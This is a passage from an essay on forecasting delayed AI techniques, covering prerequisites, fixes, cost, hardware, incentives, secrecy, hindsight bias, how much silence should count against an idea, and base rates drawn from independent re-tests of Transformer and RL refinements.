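Researchers still disagree about how much a low pass@k rules out. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get enough attempts, which suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. If so, a base model that never succeeds is strong evidence that training will fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that a suitable sequence of training problems can extend what the model can solve. The test is whether the trained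 model solves problems that the base model never solved in the same large number of attempts. If it does, a current pass@k of zero is less discouraging.

A base model's occasional successes can also mislead a forecaster. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that training can get permanently stuck if the base model chooses the right step too rarely. Training may instead strengthen faulty reasoning that sometimes reaches the right answer, because those answers also earn rewards. So a forecaster should count the successful attempts and read some of them.

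OpenAI's Universe project is an example of a laboratory going ahead without the prerequisite. *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI (Clark, 2016) announced it on 5 December 2016, when Clark worked at OpenAI. Universe let an agent practise on games, websites and other programs, using the screen and a virtual keyboard and mouse. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI teaches artificial intelligence with Universe software*, OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use this experience to master unfamiliar tasks quickly. Clark thought rich environments and computing power had become the key resource in AI, and noted that Facebook, DeepMind and Microsoft were building environments too.

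Andrej Karpathy, who worked on an agent for web pages within Universe, now says it came "way too early". He explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that an agent pressing keys and clicking at random almost never earns a reward. If a task takes ten correct clicks in a row and the screen has 20 places to click, a random agent succeeds about once in 10 trillion attempts. Later computer-using agents were built on language models, which had already learned roughly what a web page was for.

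Karpathy was speaking with hindsight, but the measured results support his explanation. Clark's newsletter, written at the time, shows that well-informed people at several companies could agree on the bottleneck and be wrong about it. Environments mattered only after the language models existed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, commenting on the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, added that abilities tend to arrive quickly once the groundwork is in place.

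A team can often detect this problem before paying for a full training run. *Wan-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a video-generating model to solve mazes. The base model almost never produced an exactly correct solution, and applying reinforcement learning directly gave poor results. After the model was trained on worked examples, reinforcement learning brought large gains.

### Missing small fixes

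A technique can also fail because of details that nobody has got right yet. *“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with three fixes for gradient descent. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts each weight, or connection strength, in the direction that reduces the error. In a network with many layers, the numbers involved easily become too large or too small for this to work.

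One fix is to shrink the random weights that a network starts with. LibreTexts' *Weight initialization* considers an artificial neuron with 1,000 inputs, half of them switched on, whose starting weights and bias have a standard deviation of 1. The neuron's total input then has a standard deviation of √501, or about 22.4. Early networks passed such totals through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose slope at 22.4 is about two ten-billionths, so gradient descent barely changes the weights. Dividing the weights, but not the bias, by √1,000 reduces the total's standard deviation to about 1.2, and the sigmoid's slope at 1.2 is about 0.18.

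The second fix replaces the sigmoid with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The third is to take larger steps when small gradients keep pointing in the same direction.

The supplement argues that all three look obvious in hindsight but took decades to find. It dates the starting-weight fix to six decades after neural networks were first proposed in 1943, and traces the adaptive steps to Geoffrey Hinton in 2012. It gives no date for the ReLU, which Kunihiko Fukushima used in a layered vision network in 1969 but which only became common around 2010.

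The other two fixes are also older than the supplement suggests. The usual reference for starting weights is Glorot and Bengio (2010). *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* observed that nobody seemed to have trained deep networks successfully before 2006, and it presented a scheme for starting weights that made training substantially faster. But researchers were already scaling starting weights by the square root of the number of inputs in the 1990s. *Efficient Backprop* (Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), a chapter that grew out of a 1996 workshop, collected such tricks. Schraudolph and Sejnowski (1995) cited a 1992 paper on the general approach of adaptive steps, though it may not have covered Hinton's exact rule.

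Researchers had found versions of these fixes, but the fixes spread slowly. The abstract of the 1998 chapter, reprinted as *Efficient backprop, neural networks* (2012), describes its tricks as "rarely exposed in serious technical publications". Chintala (2014) still presented one of them, choosing good starting weights, as useful news. It let him remove a type of layer from AlexNet, a famous image-recognition network from 2012, without losing accuracy, and other large networks needed far fewer passes through their training data. He told readers to go back to the 1998 chapter.

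These dates weaken the claim that nobody thought of the fixes for decades, but they support the supplement's warning that a field can go without a simple solution long after it becomes important. The length of the wait also depends on the starting date. According to the supplement, gradient descent on networks with several layers dates from 1967 and became popular in 1986. Counting from 1986, the wait for scaled starting weights was 12 years to the 1998 chapter or 24 years to Glorot and Bengio's paper, not 60.

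There is strong evidence that these fixes help, but nobody has measured how much of the delay in deep learning came from lacking them, and networks also lacked suitable hardware in the same years. DeepSeek's unusually high clipping limit is a similar fix for reasoning training. A forecaster has reason to suspect missing fixes when a method works for one team and not another, when training runs crash for no clear reason, or when specialists can get results only by tuning each run by hand. Shared code and detailed recipes end this sort of delay.

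### Cost

Reinforcement learning gives a model very little information per unit of computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the amount in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

In ordinary training, a model learns something from every token. GPT-4 chose among about 100,000 tokens, so specifying one takes at most about 16 bits of information. Most tokens are fairly predictable from the text before them, and Ord estimated that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of the training. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then receive only a signal of whether its answer was right, which is at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. On long software tasks, an attempt might take a million tokens.

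Even 1 bit per attempt is a maximum. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result carries the following number of bits:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, each pass/fail result gives an average of 1 bit of information when p is 50% but only 0.08 bits when p is 1%. A weak base model therefore makes training more expensive, so the same delay can look like a lack of money or a lack of capability.

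Ord concluded that the change of method cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. He cautioned that his figures are upper limits, and that models may not absorb all the information in either kind of training. He also noted that partial credit could supply more than 1 bit, and that knowing whether a solution worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

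A forecaster who knew only how little information each token supplied would have wrongly concluded that DeepSeek's technique for training R1-Zero was too expensive. Checking the model's 5.3 million solutions supplied at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte, yet its score on a hard maths contest rose about fivefold. If the average solution took 10,000 tokens, the run used about 53 billion tokens, or roughly 0.5% of the 10 trillion that Ord estimates for GPT-4's original training. This is a rough comparison of cost, because tokens don't all cost the same and a laboratory also has to pay for its failed runs.

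Testing an idea takes time as well as money. Brown told Latent Space that researchers can quickly improve a model that answers immediately, but a model that thinks for three weeks takes at least three weeks to test. He called this the strongest argument for expecting slow progress. Some tests can run in parallel, but others depend on earlier results.

Ord's figures are a calculation and don't show that cost delayed o1. To check whether cost is holding back another technique, a forecaster can multiply the tokens per attempt by the number of attempts each success requires, then compare the cost of that many tokens with what the largest laboratories spend on a training run. If the cost is ten times too high and prices are falling steadily, the forecaster may even be able to estimate roughly when the technique will become affordable. If it is already affordable, something else is causing the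 delay.

### Unsuitable hardware

Cheaper computing doesn't help an idea much if the available chips are bad at running it. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to describe cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are her main example. Their main parts existed by 1989, but ordinary processors were poorly suited to running them. Training a network means multiplying large tables of numbers, which a machine can do quickly only by doing many multiplications at once. Ordinary processors worked through instructions in sequence and spent much of their time moving data to and from memory. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games and animation, happened to be good at this kind of parallel arithmetic, and researchers began using them for neural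 networks in the 2000s. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two such cores and four GPUs.

Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited systems of logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write. Easy-to-use tools for neural networks became widely available only in the 2000s.

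Hooker worried that specialised AI chips would make it harder to try unusual ideas. A new chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so manufacturers designed for methods that customers already used. She pointed to capsule networks, a 2017 image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better, which ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on specialised ones. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, a method that repeatedly refines a whole passage instead of writing one token after another. Chips built for today's language models might hold it back even if it would be better in the long run.

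The GPU comparison is good evidence that hardware can greatly affect which ideas researchers can try. The larger historical claim is harder to test because, as Hooker admitted, it is difficult to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware. She attributes the delay in neural networks to the chips, while the online supplement attributes much the same delay to the missing fixes, and neither shows how much each cause contributed.

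Unsuitable hardware is one of the easier causes to check. A forecaster can compare how much arithmetic a method needs with how long it takes on current chips. If it needs half as much arithmetic as a rival method but takes three times as long, the hardware or its software may be to blame. Training language models to reason would have passed this check, because it used the same kind of network and chips as other language model training.

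### Incentives

An idea can be workable and affordable and still go unbuilt because no one has a strong reason to pursue it. Brown's account of OpenAI in 2023 shows how this can happen even at a company that supports the research. OpenAI had less computing power than it does now, so any it gave to reasoning research had to come from another project. Brown said the decision was very controversial and made some people unhappy. Colleagues disagreed about how important the early results were and whether they would carry over to other tasks.

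Other laboratories found such decisions even harder. A Latent Space interviewer recalled a former OpenAI executive saying that Google Brain had failed to produce a large language model early on because each researcher had a separate share of the computing power and nobody could pool enough for one big attempt. Brown agreed, comparing OpenAI to a start-up and other laboratories of that time to universities. He thought many of them had since copied OpenAI's approach.

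Careers and publishing probably matter too, though the evidence is weaker. Karpathy remembered a period of two to four years when everyone was applying reinforcement learning to games, which he now considers a mistake. A young researcher who joined in could expect colleagues, test problems and interested reviewers. Someone working on starting weights had more trouble making the result look important. The 1998 chapter's complaint about unpublished tricks fits this explanation. Nobody has measured how much either pressure delayed a particular technique.

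People's expectations also affect what they work on. Brown's 2026 lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, show that by 2017 poker and Go programs gained a great deal from extra thinking before each move. Yet in late 2021 Brown still expected a general version of this for language models to take a long time. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told him it might not be that hard. Many OpenAI researchers who worked on reinforcement learning mainly hoped to get more out of limited data, rather than to make models think for longer.

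These stories come mostly from people at the company whose bet succeeded. OpenAI also committed people and money to Universe, and that bet failed. Concentrating resources produces an answer sooner, but it doesn't reliably shorten a delay. An observer in 2022 could not have distinguished the persistence that Brown praised in Sequoia Capital's interview from stubbornness.

This kind of delay shows up as a series of encouraging small experiments that nobody repeats at a larger scale, although several laboratories could easily pay for it. A new leader, new funding or a competitor's success can end the delay. Brown described a colleague who left OpenAI for another laboratory before OpenAI announced o1, thinking the company was making too much of its reasoning models. After the announcement, the colleague's new employer changed its whole research agenda to pursue reasoning models.

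### Secrecy

Sometimes the technique already works but the public hasn't heard about it. Brown told Latent Space that in about October or November 2023 he saw conclusive signs of success with reasoning. OpenAI announced o1 ten or eleven months later, in September 2024.

This helps to explain why OpenAI took sixteen months to release o1 after May 2023, when it already had a suitable model and suitable problems. Brown was convinced after about five or six months, and OpenAI spent the rest of the time scaling up the method and turning it into a product, all out of public view. Brown gave the date from memory, and he may have been convinced sooner than his colleagues. But if the date is roughly right, OpenAI had what it needed without a clear success for only about a third as long as it seemed from outside.

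OpenAI's efforts also began earlier than its publications suggest. Brown later learned that Sutskever and others had been working on reinforcement learning around 2021, with some success. He said that this work had not produced a reasoning model but that later work built on it.

Secrecy is hard to detect because a successful project and an abandoned one can both stop producing papers. The best signs are indirect, such as a company continuing to hire for a project after it stops publishing, or reporters learning a project's internal name, as they did with Strawberry. The delay ends when the company releases a product, someone leaks the method, or a competitor finds it independently.

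### The idea does not work

Many ideas stay unbuilt because they are wrong. One failed attempt rarely proves that an idea is wrong, since a missing prerequisite or a bad starting weight can make a good idea fail. The best test is to supply whatever seems to be missing and try again.

Gandhi and colleagues ran such a test by training Llama on placeholder tokens. The placeholders should have helped if the model only needed more room before its answer, but they didn't. Tsilivis and colleagues found a similar failure when they kept training their model to predict the next token, hoping it would eventually master the 50-number task. They also proved, for a simpler kind of model, that this training fails when long examples make up less than a third of the data. An explained failure is much stronger evidence than several unexplained ones because it shows what would have to change.

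It is harder to tell why capsule networks have not become a standard part of image recognition in the nine years since 2017. Supporters can blame the chips, but sceptics can reply that nobody built better chips because the networks' advantage was too small. To settle this, somebody would have to compare their accuracy with that of a well-tuned rival that uses the same amount of arithmetic, ignoring running time. If capsule networks aren't clearly more accurate, better chips won't make them standard.

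A forecaster should become more doubtful when a method's advantage shrinks as models grow or as competitors tune their own methods more carefully. Changing excuses are another bad sign. If supporters first blame the base model, then the data and then the hardware, and the method still fails after each improves, the simplest explanation is that the method doesn't work. Independent re-tests can give a starting estimate of how often methods turn out not to work.

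### Using the cause in a forecast

The cause also affects how the expected wait changes over time, which Ruthenis and the critic disagreed about. When a technique is waiting for a stronger base model or lower costs, the wait should shorten as models improve or costs fall, and a forecaster can follow that trend. A technique that is missing a small fix is more like Ruthenis's unproved conjectures, so years of failure are little help in predicting the remaining wait. When the cause is secrecy, the public wait can end without warning.

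Several causes often act together, so removing one may only reveal the next. Universe, for example, would have needed a language model, and probably a lot of engineering after that. The table is therefore a checklist, and a technique may match more than one row.

| Cause | Advance sign | What would end the delay | Evidence that it causes delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | The base model almost never succeeds, even in many attempts, or succeeds only through faulty reasoning | A stronger base model, or training on examples of the missing skill | Measured in small experiments; the threshold for o1 is conjecture |
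| Missing small fixes | Results vary between teams, and runs crash or need tuning by hand | A published recipe and shared code | The benefit of the fixes is measured; their share of the delay is conjecture |
| Cost | Tokens per attempt times attempts per success exceeds the largest budgets | Cheaper computing, shorter attempts or more informative scores | Calculated; its effect on o1 is conjecture |
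| Unsuitable hardware | The method needs little arithmetic but runs slowly on current chips | New chips, or software that uses existing ones better | Large differences in speed are measured; their share of the delay is conjecture |
| Incentives | Small experiments succeed, but nobody repeats them at an affordable larger scale | A committed leader, new money or a competitor's success | Recollections, mostly from OpenAI |
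| Secrecy | Publications stop while hiring or leaks continue | A product release, a leak or independent discovery | One insider's approximate dates for o1 |
| The idea does not work | The advantage disappears against well-tuned rivals, or failure continues after each supposed obstacle has gone | Nothing, unless somebody changes the idea itself | Measured for particular ideas in particular settings |

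## Weighing disagreement and silence about an unbuilt idea

A forecaster who cannot find out why a technique is unbuilt still has indirect evidence in the opinions of informed people and the lack of reported success. Both are easy to misread. Once a technique succeeds, people forget how reasonable the doubts about it were, which makes it easier to dismiss doubts about the next one. While a technique is still unbuilt, people may assume from the lack of reports that it was tried and failed, even if nobody has tried it.

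### Why a success looks obvious afterwards

Knowing an outcome makes it seem to have been likely all along. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), gave students a 150-word description of an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and a list of four possible outcomes. One group read only this. Four other groups were also told which outcome had happened, but each was told a different one, so three of the four received false information. Everyone then used the description to estimate the probability of each outcome.

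Students who had read nothing about the outcome gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while those who had read that the British won gave them 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four events and several groups of students. In every comparison, students who had read a reported outcome rated it more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The effect on the odds was greatest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand.

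The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. The description mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. People can easily make the same mistake with the history of reasoning models. After STaR's training in 2022, GPT-J still failed almost nine in ten grade-school maths problems. That result now looks like a first step towards o1, but it would look like an early warning if o1 had failed.

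Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. Later studies are less consistent. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the outcome gave it a 58.9% chance at first and 49.2% when told to judge as if in foresight, so they could at least partly correct for knowing it. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* reports that people rated events as less foreseeable after learning the result, but their memories of their own expectations still shifted towards it. That shift is a reason to prefer dated documents to recollections of what people thought in 2022.

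Patent law offers a closer parallel, because nobody can patent an obvious invention and courts must judge obviousness after the invention exists. *A Nonobvious Comparison* (Mandel, 2016) describes experiments in which mock jurors read about a problem and the earlier products in the field. Some also read the inventor's solution. One problem was how to teach baseball pitching without a personal coach, and the solution was a ball with finger positions marked on it. Of the jurors who had not seen the solution, 34% thought the invention would have been obvious, compared with 71% of those who had. For a new fishing lure, the figures were 23% and 54%. Telling jurors to avoid hindsight made no significant difference.

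Some of this rise may be legitimate learning. *Not So Obvious After All* (2012), a law review article, argues that a project's outcome is good evidence of how hard it was. DeepSeek's quick replication of o1 is evidence about how hard o1 was to build, but not about what a well-informed person should have expected in 2022.

Nobody appears to have run Fischhoff's or Mandel's experiment on AI researchers judging AI techniques, so the size of the effect in this field is unknown.

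### The failures people forget

Tan (2022), who studied accepted and rejected patent applications, suggests that once evaluators know which approach won, they find it hard to see why anyone would have preferred another.

In 2023, a researcher could have given good reasons for rewarding each reasoning step or for using tree search, the two approaches that DeepSeek tried and abandoned. Another popular idea was that training on images and audio would improve a model's general reasoning. In November 2024 Aidan McLaughlin, who joined OpenAI two months later, recalled in *The Problem with Reasoners* that everyone had been discussing this idea earlier in the year. But GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on text, images and audio together, scored about the same as its predecessors on spatial reasoning tests.

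Suppose 20 ideas look equally obvious and four of them work. Ten years later, people remember all four successes but only two of the 16 failures. Two-thirds of the ideas they remember worked, although the real success rate was 20%. Anyone who judges a new idea by the remembered ones will overestimate its chance of working.

Sceptics also get less credit than they deserve, because hardly anyone remembers the arguments against the 16 ideas that failed, while the people who doubted the four successes become well-known examples of bad judgement.

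This argument is about selection effects, and its numbers are invented. Nobody appears to have compared the ideas AI researchers remember with a full list of the ideas they once thought obvious.

### Why agreement may add little

A forecaster may find that nearly all researchers hold the same opinion of a technique and take their number as strong evidence. But researchers who took similar courses, read the same papers and used the same tools are likely to make similar mistakes. If n people are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates is only as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

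n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Twenty people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 give as much information as about 1.9 independent estimates, and adding more people like them can never raise that number above 2. One equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated to theirs would add a whole independent estimate, more than any number of further colleagues could.

The formula is standard, but the correlation of 0.5 is invented. Similar training doesn't guarantee similar opinions. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), a study of peer review in machine learning, cites several experiments in which reviewers of the same manuscript agreed very little.

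There is better evidence that AI researchers misjudge how much they disagree. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the study of computer systems that handle human language, a few months after the STaR paper. They asked whether existing techniques, given all the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents predicted that 47% would agree, but only 17% of those who took a side did, the largest error in the survey.

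Respondents who were completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, though the differences were small. The main results come from 327 people, about 5% of those eligible. Of these, 73% were academics, so they may not represent the companies that later built reasoning models. Michael and colleagues didn't measure whether researchers make the same errors about techniques. But their survey shows that a forecaster can't tell from public discussion alone how much doubt there is.

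### Two doubters after o1

McLaughlin's essay is a useful record of disagreement because he published it while the question was open. By November 2024, OpenAI had shown with o1 that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked for maths and programming. It hoped the gains would spread to tasks whose answers a program couldn't check. McLaughlin disagreed, writing that "o1-style reasoners do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training."

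His main reason was that reinforcement learning works best when the score is clear and frequent, and most tasks have no such score. At school he had wondered how to train a program to write philosophy essays. He still had no better answer than using a teacher's grades as the reward, which would never let the program surpass the teacher.

He also cited early results in which OpenAI's own raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for writing, and the smaller o1-mini did no better than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. When he asked an early version of DeepSeek's R1 and an ordinary model to write a haiku, he could not tell from their reasoning which was which. OpenAI's reasoning team told him that more reinforcement learning would help models think for longer, but he expected it to damage their other abilities. He concluded that if companies built only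 better reasoners and not larger models, AI would stay at GPT-4's level for work such as planning corporate strategy or giving feedback on an essay.

This was weak evidence for such a broad claim. It came from a few tests of first-generation products, which differed from the models he compared them with in other ways besides training.

In January 2025 the essayist Gwern Branwen largely agreed with McLaughlin but was puzzled by OpenAI's confidence, asking, "Is OA [OpenAI] wrong, or do they know something I don't?" Gwern didn't expect a model that was excellent at programming to become excellent at booking plane tickets, and expected progress to level off wherever results couldn't be scored reliably. Go can be scored reliably because its rules determine the winner and a program can't get around them. In maths, a checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that the theorem was worth proving.

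Gwern considered two things OpenAI might know or believe. The first was that training on varied enough tasks might suddenly produce general skill, as more varied data seemed to have done between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The second was that models very good at programming and maths would solve the remaining research problems themselves.

Gwern sensibly counted OpenAI's confidence as evidence. Brown had seen conclusive results for o1 ten or eleven months before the public heard of it, so the company's optimism could reflect experiments that outsiders had not seen, though it could also reflect a need to attract customers and investors. A forecaster should not count Gwern and McLaughlin as two fully independent doubters, because both relied on the missing score and Gwern cited McLaughlin's essay.

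Others took positions in between. One participant in the same discussion also expected a plateau on tasks whose answers are hard to check, but noted that most tasks of interest are easier to check than to solve. *The promise of reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025) predicted that the main result would be AI with narrowly superhuman skill at abstract tasks whose answers are easy to check.

### How the doubts turned out

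In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of how these gains spread. They trained a base model with 4 billion parameters on 5,000 maths problems, using a program to check the answers. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation, rose from 4.3% to 29.9%, and its score on a second test, Arena-Hard, rose from 26.5% to 64.2%. Some of this gain may have come from the base model simply learning to answer questions, though training the same model to imitate 5,000 chat conversations lowered both scores.

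Yin and colleagues also trained the model on 5,000 chat requests, using a reward model that had learned human preferences to score its answers. That raised the two results to 61.2% and 79.4%. Another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, reached only 30.3% and 65.0%, so more checkable questions did little for conversation. The model trained on chat scored 79.2% on a standard maths test, almost as high as the 79.8% scored by the model trained on maths.

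Researchers have also made progress on the missing score. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had a small model write several stories for each prompt, and used a fixed copy of the original model to compare them in pairs. A story's reward was the share of the other stories that it beat. Training began with one judging criterion and added another every 100 steps, with half the weight on the newest, to make it harder for the model to exploit any single criterion. Human judges preferred the trained model to the original in 70.5% of comparisons. The method depends on checking being easier than solving, which is often the case.

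When the researchers used a fixed list of criteria instead, the training score kept rising but the stories soon stopped improving, much as Gwern had expected. Motwani and colleagues report that the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks has widened as labs have expanded reinforcement learning. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) adds that models trained without a reliable check still tend to write fluent but poor text.

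McLaughlin was wrong that the gains would not spread, but he and Gwern were right that they would be much smaller where no program can check the answer. The controlled evidence comes from small models. Leading models have gone far beyond GPT-4 since 2024, but their developers also changed the data, the scores and sometimes the model size, so their progress is a poor test of McLaughlin's claim. Someone who ignored both doubters because o1 had just succeeded would have expected writing to improve about as fast as maths.

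### How much silence should count

Silence about an idea is harder to weigh than an essay because it contains no reasons. Nobody appears to have tested whether AI researchers take silence as a sign that the idea failed. The closest experiment, *Prior and Prejudice*, used explicit rejection instead of silence, telling some novice reviewers before they read a paper that a conference had rejected it. It reports a bias against such papers.

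A simple calculation shows how much silence ought to count. Let p be the probability, at the start, that an idea works. If it does work, let s be the chance that a year passes without any public sign of success. An idea that doesn't work never shows one. After n silent years, Bayes' rule gives:

chance that the idea works = (p × s^n) ÷ (p × s^n + 1 − p)

Suppose 500 of 1,000 ideas work, and s is 0.7. After three years, about 34% of the working ideas, or 172, are still unseen, as are all 500 that don't work. The chance that an unseen idea works is therefore 172 in 672, or 26%. If s is 0.95, 429 of the working ideas are still unseen and the chance is 46%.

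| Yearly chance that a working idea stays unseen (s) | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 11% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 41% | 26% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 49% | 46% | 44% |

Each silent year multiplies the idea's odds of working by s. For the earlier examples with an average wait of two years, s is about 0.61.

The difficult part is choosing s. A forecaster can split it into three estimates:

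s = 1 − (chance of a serious attempt that year × chance that it succeeds if the idea works × chance that the public hears of it)

If these chances are 60%, 50% and 100%, s is 0.7. If a missing prerequisite reduces the chance of a serious attempt to 10%, s rises to 0.95. Secrecy can have the same effect. If the chance of a serious attempt stays at 60% but the public hears of only one success in six, s is also 0.95.

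The value of s can also change over time. For reinforcement learning on reasoning, the silence lasted from March 2022 to September 2024. If a forecaster had started with even odds and used an s of 0.7 throughout, the chance that the technique worked would have fallen to 29%. Using 0.95 until May 2023, when a suitable base model existed, raises that to 37%. Also using 0.95 for the ten months a laboratory might need to turn a private success into a product raises it to 43%. These values of s are guesses, but they show that two and a half years of silence need not have been strong evidence against the idea.

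The formula assumes that an unworkable idea produces no news. If researchers usually published their failures, silence would count less against an idea, because people would probably have heard about a failed attempt too. But many laboratories never describe their failures, and DeepSeek described its own only after R1 had succeeded.

A supporter can also easily misuse the formula by always setting s close to 1, which lets them keep believing in an idea forever. To prevent this, a forecaster should write down in advance what is missing and how far s will fall once somebody supplies it.

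### The case for discounting dissent

The starting probability often matters more than the silence. If p is 10%, three years of silence reduce it to 3.7% when s is 0.7 and to 8.7% when s is 0.95. Either way, the idea will probably fail. If most neglected ideas are like this, a laboratory that ignores every complaint about them will usually be right. Its researchers may also seem prejudiced only because they know of failed experiments that outsiders have never heard about.

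This is a good reason to discount the supporters of neglected ideas, on average, but not people who doubt popular ones, as McLaughlin did. If most ideas fail, doubters start with an advantage. But a laboratory that treats every 9% chance as zero will miss the nine ideas in 100 that work, and those may matter more than the other 91.

Testing whether the field gives dissent too little weight would require a record that begins before the outcomes are known. For each idea, it would include the date of the proposal, a definition of success, a rating of how obvious the idea seemed, and probabilities from both supporters and doubters. Every serious attempt would be added, including the failures. Researchers could then check how often the obvious ideas worked and whether giving dissenters more weight would have improved the forecasts.

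McLaughlin's prediction could not go into such a record as written, because he gave no date or probability and did not define "meaningfully". A usable version might have given an 80% chance that, by the end of 2026, no model trained by reinforcement learning only on maths and code would win more than 60% of blind writing comparisons with its starting model.

*rTaste* (2026), a test of how well AI agents judge research ideas, already has parts of this record. It registers the experiments that AI models propose after reading a paper, along with forecasts, and reviewers estimate how many of ten researchers would have listed the same experiment. The reviewers did not see the forecasts, but they did see material from the finished experiment, so hindsight could still have affected their ratings. Novelty was also hard to judge. Two AI judges compared the same 415 proposals with existing work, and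 one rated 387 of them distinct while the other rated 298. Their agreement was 0.27, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A useful record would also have to be large. If 10% of ideas work, a list of 100 will usually contain between 4 and 16 successes. That range is too wide to tell whether a forecast of 8% was better than one of 12%.

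## Estimating the chance of success from re-tests

Until somebody keeps such a record, the best substitute is the *re-test*, an independent comparison of published techniques under equal conditions. The share of techniques that still work in re-tests gives a forecaster a *base rate*, the frequency with which similar things have succeeded before. Judging by recent re-tests, roughly one in ten published refinements gives a real gain at large scale. The rate is probably lower for untried ideas, and either estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

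### How many techniques survive

The clearest count comes from *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, May 2026), which tested 19 changes to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. The team built each change into a model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained every model on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings, and averaged each model's accuracy over 12 standard tests.

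The researchers also trained the unmodified model three times from different random starting points. Its average score had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points, so a change had to add more than 0.4 points to be distinguishable from chance. Six changes did. But if each of 19 comparisons has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^19, or 62%. Only two changes passed a stricter threshold that allows for this. One was HybridNorm, but training then failed in all three attempts to use it at 3 billion parameters. The other was Softpick, which added 0.9 points by making the model completely ignore words that would have received less than average attention.

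One success in 19 may be an undercount. Seven promising changes, including Softpick, finished training at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the unmodified model by 0.9 to 1.7 points. But the researchers trained the unmodified model only once at that size, and if that run was unlucky, all seven changes would look good.

Measuring accuracy also revealed failures that researchers would have missed by looking only at *loss*, the usual measure of a model's error in predicting the next token. For example, a change called Sigmoid Attention raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut accuracy by 16 points.

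Five years earlier, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 40 older changes on a model with 223 million parameters. Most gave no meaningful improvement. Zhao and colleagues put the number of successes at about five, though the count is higher if it includes changes that slowed the model or added parameters. Several of the successful designs came from the codebase that Narang's team used, so some techniques may depend on programming details that published descriptions leave out. Narang's team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its versions, and all six who replied confirmed that the versions were correct.

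Later work confirms the low success rate but also shows that the 2021 re-test identified some very useful techniques. Two of them, SwiGLU and RMSNorm, are now part of the standard model that Zhao's team used as its baseline. Another, mixture of experts, uses only part of the network for each token and is common in large models.

Refinements to reinforcement learning have done no better. In September 2026, *DataFlex-RL* compared eight methods of selecting or reweighting practice problems and three methods of adjusting the mix of subjects. GRPO with randomly chosen problems raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 7.76 points. None of the 11 refinements reliably added to that gain, although longer training or other settings might have helped them.

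GRPO itself passed a harder test the next month. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared it with a carefully tuned rival method that, like STaR, samples many solutions and learns only from the correct ones. GRPO scored 8 to 11 points higher on the main test. Training GRPO on a curated set of problems instead of a mixed one lowered its score by 1.0 point, well within the margin of error. A forecaster should therefore ask whether a new idea gives the model a different kind of training signal or adjusts a method that already works, as most re-tested ideas do.

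### Under-tuned baselines

A technique often fails a re-test because its inventors compared it with a weak baseline. The most important setting in a training method is usually the *learning rate*, which controls how far each step changes the weights. If the inventors tune the learning rate for their own method but copy an old one for the baseline, some of the reported gain comes from the tuning.

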